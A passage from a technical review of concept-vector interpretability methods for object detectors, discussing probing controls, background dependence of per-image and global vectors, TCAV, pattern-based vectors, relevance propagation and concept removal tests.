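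A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The linear probe's higher selectivity supports the preference for weighted sums, but its accuracy on random tags shows that simple linear models can also memorise a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still recommends this baseline and treats high accuracy as evidence about the representation only if accuracy on random labels is much lower.

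Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Ranking detector layers by selectivity instead of per-image IoU could also change their order. Hewitt and Liang found that weight decay and smaller probes could reduce memorising with little loss of accuracy, but early stopping did not help. The penalties on large weights in the 2023 version of the per-image method may therefore have limited chance fits better than the 2025 version does.

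For a detector, the control would be a mask from another photograph, which keeps the compact shape of a real object. Scrambling the pixels of the true mask would make the test too easy to pass, because smooth activations can't reproduce a scattered pattern. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for sequences, swapping whole series of labels between inputs. Its control probes scored 0.50 on a task with two equally likely answers, no better than guessing, while the real probes were nearly perfect. The control probes had many sequences to fit, so they could learn nothing from the swapped labels. A per-image vector has only one mask to fit, so it would probably do better than guessing even with the wrong mask, and the control would measure by how much.

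*Probing via Prompting* (2022) warns against reading too much into such a control. Its method, which uses prompts to read information from a language model, got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, would have ranked it last among the methods compared, although another test in the paper pointed the other way. The paper's explanation is that a representation may still contain information that predicts random labels. ELMo's activations, for example, identify the word, and a detector's activations may identify the position. A high score on swapped masks could therefore come from information about position rather than from chance. Either way, that part of the score should be subtracted when measuring how well the activations represent a concept such as cars.

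Testing per-image vectors on an untrained network, like the one Paulke and colleagues used to compare clusters, would show how high a vector can score when the network has learned nothing. Mikriukov and colleagues report results for neither an untrained network nor swapped masks, so we don't know how much of a per-image IoU of 0.68 would remain after subtracting either baseline.

Chance can't be the whole explanation, because averaged vectors are still useful on new photographs. Schwalbe and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.48 for them in late layers. Averaging should mostly cancel the accidental parts of different vectors, so the averaged vectors would be useless if they contained nothing else.

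### One cat against one sofa

Even a perfectly reliable fit would depend on what else is in the image. Mikriukov and colleagues describe a cat on a sofa as roughly "fluffy" minus "sofa". If a dog lies on the same sofa, fluffiness no longer singles out the cat, and the vector has to encode whatever distinguishes cats from dogs.

A small invented example shows how strongly the background can affect a per-image vector. Suppose the activation pixel is $(3, 1, 1)$ for a cat, $(1, 3, 0)$ for a sofa and $(1, 0, 3)$ for a lawn. The cat's activation minus the background's serves as a simple stand-in for the fit. This gives $(2, -2, 1)$ for the cat on the sofa and $(2, 1, -2)$ for the cat on the lawn. Each vector perfectly separates the cat from the background in its own photograph, with a weighted sum of 5 on the cat and $-4$ on the background. In the other photograph, the sum is 5 on both. The two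 vectors are at right angles, although the cat's activations are identical in both photographs.

Mikriukov and colleagues consider this dependence useful. In their retrieval tests, a cat beside a monitor brought up other cats beside monitors or laptops, a person with a surfboard brought up scenes of surfing and other water sports, and a capybara with a person behind it brought up capybaras with people. Someone studying how a network handles animals near people could collect examples this way. Retrieval can also reveal when a network groups images differently than a person would, as when a baseball player brought up skiers. An unusual vector may point to a familiar object in a strange setting, which a method that looks for unusual objects could miss.

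A per-image vector becomes misleading when someone takes it as the network's representation of a cat, because the negative weight for "sofa" in the example is not a property of cats. Two groups of vectors may seem to represent two kinds of cat but differ only in the furniture. The groups of near and distant cars could be affected too, since a distant car usually has more road and sky around it. Testing this would require putting the same car on different backgrounds.

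Features of grass can also help a global vector identify cows if the cows in its training set nearly always stand on grass. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast with per-image vectors when they say that global methods separate the concept from its background completely.

### Replacing the backgrounds

Schwalbe and colleagues measured how much global vectors depend on the background. They took 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, a set of ImageNet photographs with masks, cut out each object along its mask, and put it on a new background in one of three ways:

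- **Pasted scenes.** The background is a photograph from Places205, a collection of scenes in 205 categories.
- **Voronoi patches.** Eight random points divide the image into cells, each made up of the pixels nearest to one point. Every cell shows a piece of a different or randomly shifted scene.
- **Generated scenes.** An image generator called Würstchen produces the background from text prompts for categories such as jungle, desert, space and abstract patterns.

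To avoid backgrounds that already contain the concept, they ran the classifier ViT on each one and discarded it if the concept was among the top five predictions.

Schwalbe and colleagues fitted both Net2Vec's vectors and averaged per-image vectors in an early, a middle and a late layer of seven networks. Only YOLOv5 and DETR are detectors, while VGG16, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and Swin are classifiers. The published scores are averages over all seven, so they don't show the effect on detectors alone, though Schwalbe and colleagues report similar trends in every network.

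In the main test, vectors fitted to ordinary photographs were scored on objects pasted onto ten groups of backgrounds: architecture, indoor rooms, water, machinery, open land, forest, gardens, fields, snow and roads. The next table gives the change in IoU for late layers, relative to the same concept on arbitrary backgrounds. Each cell lists the figure for Net2Vec first, then the one for averaged vectors.

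| Concept | Indoors | Fields | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −17.8%, −15.6% | +10.9%, +12.8% | −6.8%, −2.5% |
| Person | −1.7%, −4.3% | +1.1%, +3.9% | −2.3%, +1.9% |
| Cat | +8.4%, +6.9% | −1.9%, −1.5% | +2.1%, +0.5% |
| Cow | −19.1%, −14.4% | +8.8%, +7.6% | +0.2%, +0.5% |
| Horse | −12.5%, −10.1% | +8.0%, +7.0% | −0.1%, +1.9% |
| African elephant | −12.6%, −11.7% | +5.5%, +5.4% | −2.2%, −2.8% |
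| Wild boar | −6.9%, −8.3% | +6.1%, +4.6% | +0.7%, +0.1% |
| Red fox | −10.0%, −12.7% | +3.5%, +4.8% | −0.9%, −2.4% |
| Grand piano | −13.6%, −7.4% | +6.4%, +4.1% | −6.2%, −4.5% |
| Street sign | −12.9%, −8.8% | +9.5%, +3.7% | −9.7%, −5.3% |

The machinery group, which contains only engine rooms, causes the largest drops. Net2Vec's IoU falls by 27.5% for cars and 32.5% for trains, but by only 0.3% for cats. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that the rich texture makes these scenes difficult.

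### Animals on the road

Schwalbe and colleagues call the drops in IoU on roads alarming, and their conclusion gives the example of wild animals, which the vectors find less well there. Their figures support this only weakly. For ImageNetS50, roads lower the IoU by an average of 2.7% with either kind of vector, for example from 0.450 to about 0.438. The red fox loses less than that, and the wild boar loses nothing. For cows and horses, the two large animals in PASCAL VOC most likely to stand on a road, the average change across the two methods is slightly above zero. The tables give no margins of error, so changes of one or two per cent may be noise.

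The paper also argues that foxes do better on fields because the vector uses the field as evidence for the fox, even though one would expect an animal to blend into vegetation. But nearly everything does better on fields, including grand pianos, which gain more than foxes with Net2Vec. Grand pianos also lose 13.6% indoors, where they are usually found. Plain backgrounds seem to make any object easier to separate and cluttered ones harder, whether or not the object usually appears there. Evidence of a learned association therefore has to come from concepts that go against the general trend. Cats are the best example, since they gain indoors while most other concepts lose.

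Missing labels may explain much of the 6.8% drop for cars and the 9.7% drop for street signs on road backgrounds. These backgrounds are highways and crosswalks, where unlabelled cars and signs are common, and the filter removes only scenes that ViT strongly associates with the concept. If a vector for "car" correctly marks an unlabelled car in the pasted background, this counts as an error. Schwalbe and colleagues doubt that label noise explains the whole drop, and they got the same trends at lower IoU without the filter. They suggest using backgrounds with their own masks, which would settle the question.

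Large background effects exist, but a large animal on a road, the case carmakers worry about most, isn't a clear example of one.

### Averaged vectors depend more on the scenery

In the same tables, Net2Vec's IoU on PASCAL VOC is on average 4% higher on the original photographs than on arbitrary pasted backgrounds, while the difference for averaged vectors is 13%. On ImageNetS50, the differences are 3% for Net2Vec and 7% for averaged vectors. Averaged vectors therefore lose more when the usual background is replaced, as expected if each per-image vector encodes some of its own background and averaging removes only the part that varies. Pasting also leaves unnatural edges around an object, but both kinds of vector are tested on the same pasted images.

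Schwalbe and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare vectors fitted to the same concepts on different backgrounds. With every method, the vectors differed clearly between backgrounds, and the per-image vectors differed by far the most. In the noise test by Mikriukov and colleagues, faint Gaussian noise barely changed a vector, so ordinary instability of the fit can't easily explain these differences. Averaging the per-image vectors removed most of the difference, and the averages seemed somewhat more stable across backgrounds than Net2Vec's vectors.

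### Fitting on random backgrounds

A vector may do poorly on new backgrounds because the training photographs show the concept in too few settings, or because the network's activations for the object themselves depend on the setting. Testing on new backgrounds can't distinguish these causes, so Schwalbe and colleagues also fitted vectors to photographs with random backgrounds. If this improves a vector, the original training photographs were at least partly the cause, and any weakness that remains may come from the network.

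Both Net2Vec's vectors and averaged vectors improved on random backgrounds, most clearly in early layers, and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. Cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people were among the concepts that improved most, which suggests that their training photographs had been too uniform. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per photograph brought no further benefit over using one. Voronoi patches, which show many scenes at once, did not clearly improve on a single pasted scene.

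Part of the gain could come from the pasting, because the training and test images both contain cut-out objects and a vector could use their sharp outlines to find them. The stable scores on untouched photographs show that the vectors don't depend on these outlines, but the outlines may still have contributed to the gain. The remaining weakness in engine rooms doesn't necessarily mean that the network is biased against objects there. Engine rooms contain so many shapes and textures that they may be difficult for any weighted sum.

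### Proposed remedies

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest fitting one vector to a single object on many backgrounds, for example by pasting a cutout of one cat onto a series of random scenes. The vector would still be specific to that cat but no longer to its original background. They also suggest moving the cat around the image so that the vector does not rely on position. Using more images would also reduce chance fits, because there would be more positions per weight. However, retrieval could no longer find cats in similar surroundings.

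Schwalbe and colleagues have tried part of this by fitting per-image vectors to objects on new backgrounds, but they still used only one image for each vector. Their Voronoi patches come closest because they surround an object with pieces of up to eight scenes.

Using a separate vector for each object would avoid mixing near and distant cars, but each vector would still separate its car from one particular street. Mikriukov and colleagues mention the cost of labelling objects separately, although MS COCO already has such labels. They suggest removing the other cars from the photograph by inpainting, in which software fills a gap in an image with plausible scenery, but leave this to future work.

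They also leave the penalty that keeps a per-image vector close to the global one to future work. It would limit chance fits, because a vector could move away from the global one only if this made the mask much better. It would not remove the influence of scenery, since Net2Vec's global vectors depend on the background too. A global vector fitted on random backgrounds would be a better reference point, and Schwalbe and colleagues have shown that pasting each photograph's object into one new scene is enough to produce it.

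## From a reconstructed concept to the detector's output

A layer can encode a concept that the detector doesn't use. Suppose one channel of a layer is high on cars and another is high on wheels, and the filters that lead to the boxes use only the wheel channel. A vector with all its weight on the car channel reconstructs every car label perfectly, but setting that channel to 0 everywhere wouldn't change any box. If a hedge hid a car's wheels, the vector would still reconstruct the car's label perfectly, but the detector would miss the car.

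Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether image classifiers relied on the image or on a word printed on it. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed on it. In one version of the training data, the word always matched the photograph, so a network could classify every picture by the word alone. In the other versions, they replaced some of the words at random. They then tested the networks on photographs without words. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image than on the word, however often the word had matched in training. For cucumbers, they sometimes relied on the image and sometimes on the word. The training pictures contained both, so only a test on the output could show which one a network used.

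### How sensitive a score is to a concept

TCAV, the method from the same paper, measures use with a derivative. It moves the activations $a(x)$ of an image $x$ slightly along a concept vector $v$ of length 1 and checks how much the class score $h$ changes:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a(x) + \varepsilon v) - h(a(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

If $S(x)$ is positive, slightly more of the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that slightly more stripes would raise the zebra score in 90% of zebra photographs. Since even a random set of images yields a vector, Kim and colleagues typically refit the vector 500 times against different random images and accept the result only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

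The TCAV score counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their size. If all the sensitivities are close to 0, a slightly different concept vector can flip most of the signs and move the score from near 0 to near 1. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies this all-or-nothing count as a source of large variance. The sensitivities are also derivatives, so they describe only the effect of very small changes. The method in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) moves the activations a finite distance and recomputes the output, which gave a meaningful sensitivity for single images where TCAV did not.

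A classifier has one score per class for each image, but YOLOv5 has 80 class scores for each of 25,200 candidate boxes. Applying TCAV therefore requires choosing a box and one of its numbers, such as the score for "car". This choice has to come before the software removes duplicate boxes, because that step keeps or discards whole boxes and has no useful derivative. Averaging over boxes is risky, since a concept may raise the score of one box and lower that of another.

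One also has to choose where in the image to add the concept. With one weight per channel, a natural version of the sensitivity for box $b$ is

$$S_b = \sum_{(i,j) \in P} g_b(i,j) \cdot v,$$

where $g_b(i,j)$ is the gradient of the box's score at one position and $P$ is the chosen set of positions. If $P$ covers the car itself and $v$ stands for "car", $S_b$ measures whether stronger car features would raise the car's score. If $P$ covers the surroundings of a frisbee and $v$ stands for "dog", it measures whether a dog nearby would help the detector find the frisbee.

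According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), vectors for the same concept in different layers may affect the output differently, and a vector can depend on where in the image the concept appeared.

### Pattern-based vectors

A vector that detects a concept well can give a wrong estimate of the concept's effect on the output. In the earlier example with cars and bright light, the best classifier had weights $(1, -1)$, while the pattern-based vector, PatCAV, pointed in the direction $(1, 0)$. Suppose a box's score is $a_1 + 2a_2$. Adding a car raises channel 1 by 1 and leaves channel 2 unchanged, so the score rises by 1. The pattern-based vector gives a sensitivity of 1, which is correct. The classifier's vector gives $1 - 2 = -1$ before scaling to length 1, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that cars lower the score.

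Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, introduced the pattern-based vector to avoid such errors. If $t$ is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, the vector is

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\text{cov}(a, t)}{\sigma_t^2},$$

computed separately for each channel. It also handles differences in scale better. If a channel's values were 1,000 times larger, a classifier could give it a much smaller weight and get the same sum, whereas the pattern-based weight would grow with the channel.

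To test the vectors, Pahde and colleagues added artificial concepts to images, such as timestamps on photographs of skin. They then compared each image with and without the concept to measure how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the direction of this change, although the classifiers' vectors separated the images better. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the two kinds of vector were almost identical with 10 training examples but differed with 50.

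Net2Vec's vectors and per-image vectors share the classifier's weakness. But a pattern-based vector also includes background. For example, if cars usually appear on roads, the average activation with a car includes road features.

### Tracing one detection through a global vector

Motzkus and colleagues combine a global vector with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides an output score among the parts of the network that produced it. If a unit's value of 4 is the sum of contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs, and the unit has a relevance of 8, the inputs get 6 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer assigns relevance to the pixels. When contributions have opposite signs, the shares can be much larger than the relevance being divided. With contributions of 5 and −4, a relevance of 8 is split into 40 and −32, so many versions of LRP favour positive contributions or count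 only those.

The combined method, global-to-local Concept Attribution, works as follows:

1. Fit a global vector for a concept, such as "wheel", in one layer, using TCAV's classifier, PatCAV or Net2Vec.
2. Run the detector on a photograph and choose what to explain: a single detection, a group of detections, or all positive outputs.
3. Propagate relevance back from the chosen output to the layer.
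4. Project the relevance onto the concept vector.
5. Propagate the result back to the pixels.

For a detected bicycle, ordinary LRP highlights features all over it, while the new heatmap concentrates on the wheels. Comparing the relevance with and without the projection also gives a rough estimate of how much of the detection's relevance passes through the "wheel" concept.

Projecting relevance onto a concept vector can assign relevance to channels that the detection did not depend on. Suppose a detection gives two channels the relevance $(5, 0)$, and the concept vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$. An ordinary projection gives $(3.2, 2.4)$, so the second channel gains relevance. Multiplying each channel's relevance by its weight in the concept vector would instead give $(4, 0)$, leaving the second channel at zero. The published formula is a plain product and could mean either operation, but the text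 calls it a projection. Motzkus and colleagues note that the total relevance no longer stays constant from layer to layer.

They tested the method on SSD and Faster R-CNN, both trained on MS COCO, with concepts from BRODEN such as eyes, ears, wheels and plants. For the classifier-based vectors, they used only concepts that the classifier recognised with more than 85% accuracy. When measured by the share of positive relevance that falls inside the concept label, Net2Vec did best for most concepts in its best layer, as expected of a method fitted to masks. PatCAV scored lower in most layers because its heatmaps also covered other parts of the object and the background, but it did best for plants.

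Motzkus and colleagues also removed pixels in the order given by the heatmap and tracked the detection's class score. The score fell much faster than with random removal, most clearly for PatCAV. This shows that the pixels matter to the detection, but not that they matter because of the concept. They suggest that PatCAV may do well because it highlights generally useful features. The relevance in the concept's direction also fell as they removed the pixels, but this is weaker evidence because the same vector determined both the order of removal and the quantity measured.

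When Motzkus and colleagues sorted photographs by the share of the detection attributed to "wheel", neighbouring photographs showed wheels of similar size, orientation and vehicle type. A global vector might represent the medium-sized wheels of a bicycle seen from the side but miss small wheels on aeroplanes and office chairs. A low share for "wheel" can therefore mean either that the detector didn't use the wheel or that the vector doesn't fit this kind of wheel. Replacing the global vector with cluster vectors could help distinguish these cases.

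They also looked for features that a detector shouldn't need. For some people that SSD detected, the heatmaps showed positive relevance on a surfboard, skis or a stop sign. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens or whether the detector would have missed the person without the object.

### Following relevance through single channels

Concept relevance propagation, introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022), needs no concept labels. It treats each channel as a concept. During the backward pass, it keeps only the relevance that flows through a chosen channel, which gives a heatmap for that channel. To learn what the channel stands for, a person looks at the images in which the channel had the highest relevance. Achtibat and colleagues prefer these to the images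 with the highest activation, because a channel can be very active without affecting the output.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues extended the method to object detectors and segmentation networks, which label every pixel, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022). For a detector, they start with the score of one class for one box and set all other outputs to 0, so each box gets its own explanation. The explanation covers the box's class but not its position. They applied the method to YOLOv5, YOLOv6 and two segmentation networks.

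To check whether a channel's relevance reflects how much the detector uses it, they set channels to 0, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the box's class score fell. They repeated this with channels ranked by gradient and by activation, for 100 detections and several layers. The table shows the published results for the detectors. A higher faithfulness score means the class score fell faster, and the last two columns show how many channels account for 80% of the total.

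| Channels ranked by | Faithfulness, YOLOv5 | Faithfulness, YOLOv6 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv5 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (basic LRP rule) | 2.43 | 1.42 | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| Gradient | 1.81 | 1.10 | 36.7% | 28.4% |
| Activation | 1.49 | 0.82 | 68.3% | 45.9% |

Switching off the most active channels harms detection less than switching off the most relevant ones, which is direct evidence that the information detectors encode differs from the information they use. Even when channels are ranked by relevance, a detection in YOLOv5 depends on about a third of a layer's channels, so examining channels one at a time only partly explains it.

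Motzkus and colleagues describe this method as a special case of theirs, in which the concept vector has a 1 for one channel and zeros elsewhere. Their method can handle a concept spread over many channels, but it can only test for concepts that someone has chosen and labelled, whereas following single channels can reveal something nobody thought to look for.

### Frisbees, dogs and surfboards

Dreyer and colleagues used the channel heatmaps to find detections that rely on an object's surroundings. Their context score for a channel is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box. Activations are a poor substitute for relevance because a channel for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in the photograph. A score based on activations would therefore count the other giraffes as background when explaining the box around one of them.

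To check the context scores, they replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. In YOLOv5, the scores from the heatmaps differed from this measurement by 15.7 percentage points (root mean square), and the scores from activations by 37.7.

In YOLOv6, channels that respond to dogs were relevant for detecting frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the dog from one photograph by inpainting, the detector missed the frisbee. When they instead set three dog channels to 0, the frisbee's score before the final sigmoid fell by about 6% in photographs with a dog and hardly changed in photographs without one.

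A 6% drop is small, since if the value before the sigmoid falls from 1 to 0.94, the score falls only from 0.73 to 0.72. The missed frisbee is a larger effect, but it is a single example, and inpainting changes more than three channels. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that removing something from an image means filling the gap with other content, which may introduce new concepts. Setting channels to 0 avoids this, but it also removes whatever else those channels encode.

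The detector relies more on person features to detect surfboards than on surfboard features to detect people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Setting three person-related channels to 0 lowered surfboard scores more than setting surfboard channels to 0 lowered person scores. In four photographs in the preprint, Dreyer and colleagues made the detector miss the surfboard by switching off three of the layer's 512 channels. Because these experiments change the network and measure the output, they are stronger evidence than any heatmap that the detector uses these features. However, four chosen photographs don't show how common such failures are.

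### False and missed detections

Suppose a detector reports a person where there is only a surfboard stuck in the sand. Relevance can be traced back from the false box's score. Following single channels might show that the score came through channels for surfboards or beaches, and projecting the relevance onto a concept vector for "surfboard" would test that explanation directly. If a concept vector for "person" also marks the surfboard, the confusion was already present in that vector's layer.

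A missed person is harder to explain because there is no reported box to start from. One could instead use the candidate box that best overlaps the person, but its score is low, so dividing up that score mainly explains the little evidence the detector had. Motzkus and colleagues' option of explaining all outputs together ignores negative outputs. TCAV's sensitivity is more useful here because it measures what would have raised the score.

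When a detector misses a person, concept vectors can help find where the information was lost. If a global vector fitted to other photographs marks the person in a late layer, the information reached that layer but later layers did not use it. If it doesn't, the layer may have lost the person, or the vector may not suit this kind of person. A per-image vector fitted to the person's label could distinguish these two cases, provided it clearly outperformed the control fitted to a mask from another photograph.

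### Unusual vectors and detection errors

If images with unusual per-image vectors were also the ones a detector gets wrong, the vectors could help engineers find weaknesses. Mikriukov and colleagues raise this question but leave it to future work. They also write that the overlap between cars, trucks and buses might lead to detection errors, but they do not compare it with the detector's actual errors.

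Their examples make a link plausible, since a blurred cat or a person with only a hand in view should be hard to detect. But small objects tend to be harder to detect and to have less reliable vectors, so the two could be correlated even if the vectors contained no information beyond size. A useful test would compare objects of similar size. It would also have to account for photographs in which the detector finds only some of the cars, because the per-image vector covers all of them. For confusion between classes, one could check whether the trucks with vectors close to those of cars are the ones the detector labels as cars.

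*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) addresses a related problem without concept vectors. Its method alters labelled images in ways that keep the labels valid, runs an unchanged detector on them, and records how detections and false alarms vary with the score cut-off. A monitor then estimates this behaviour from the detector's internal response to one unlabelled image. Such a monitor would be a good baseline, since unusual concept vectors would have to predict errors better than it does to justify the labelling effort.

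### Removing a concept direction

The most direct test of use is to remove a concept from the activations and run the rest of the detector. In *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), this means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the concept vector:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v.$$

The paper uses this to test which concepts an image classifier relies on to tell one class from another, such as beagles from English foxhounds. In the first toy photograph, the centre of the car had the activation pixel $(3, 1)$, and the concept vector was $(2, -1)$. The weighted sum and $v \cdot v$ are both 5, so the vector is subtracted once, giving $(3, 1) - (2, -1) = (1, 2)$. The new weighted sum is 0, so the vector no longer marks the position as car. But channel 2 has doubled, because subtracting a negative weight increases it. If the box's score changes, the cause could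 be the loss of "car" or the rise in channel 2.

Changing a detector's representation also requires a rule for where to make the change. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) describes such a rule, but for a different purpose, and the vectors it adds don't stand for named concepts. The rule selects the grid positions inside an object's box, plus a margin of two positions on every side, and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. As a control, the paper adds random vectors of the same total size at the same positions. A test of "car" would need that control too, since any large enough disturbance can lower a score.

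The measurement should separate the effect on the target from the effect on everything else in the scene. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes the surroundings of objects in images, scores the altered object on its own and then all objects in the image. The same two scores would show whether removing the concept "car" affects only the detection of the car or disrupts detection across the whole scene.

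One could test whether sub-concepts matter to a detector by removing their cluster vectors. If they do, removing the vector for distant cars should lower the scores of distant cars more than those of near ones, and removing the vector for near cars should do the opposite. If both removals had the same effect on all cars, the clusters would describe how the vectors fit the images but not how the detector finds cars.
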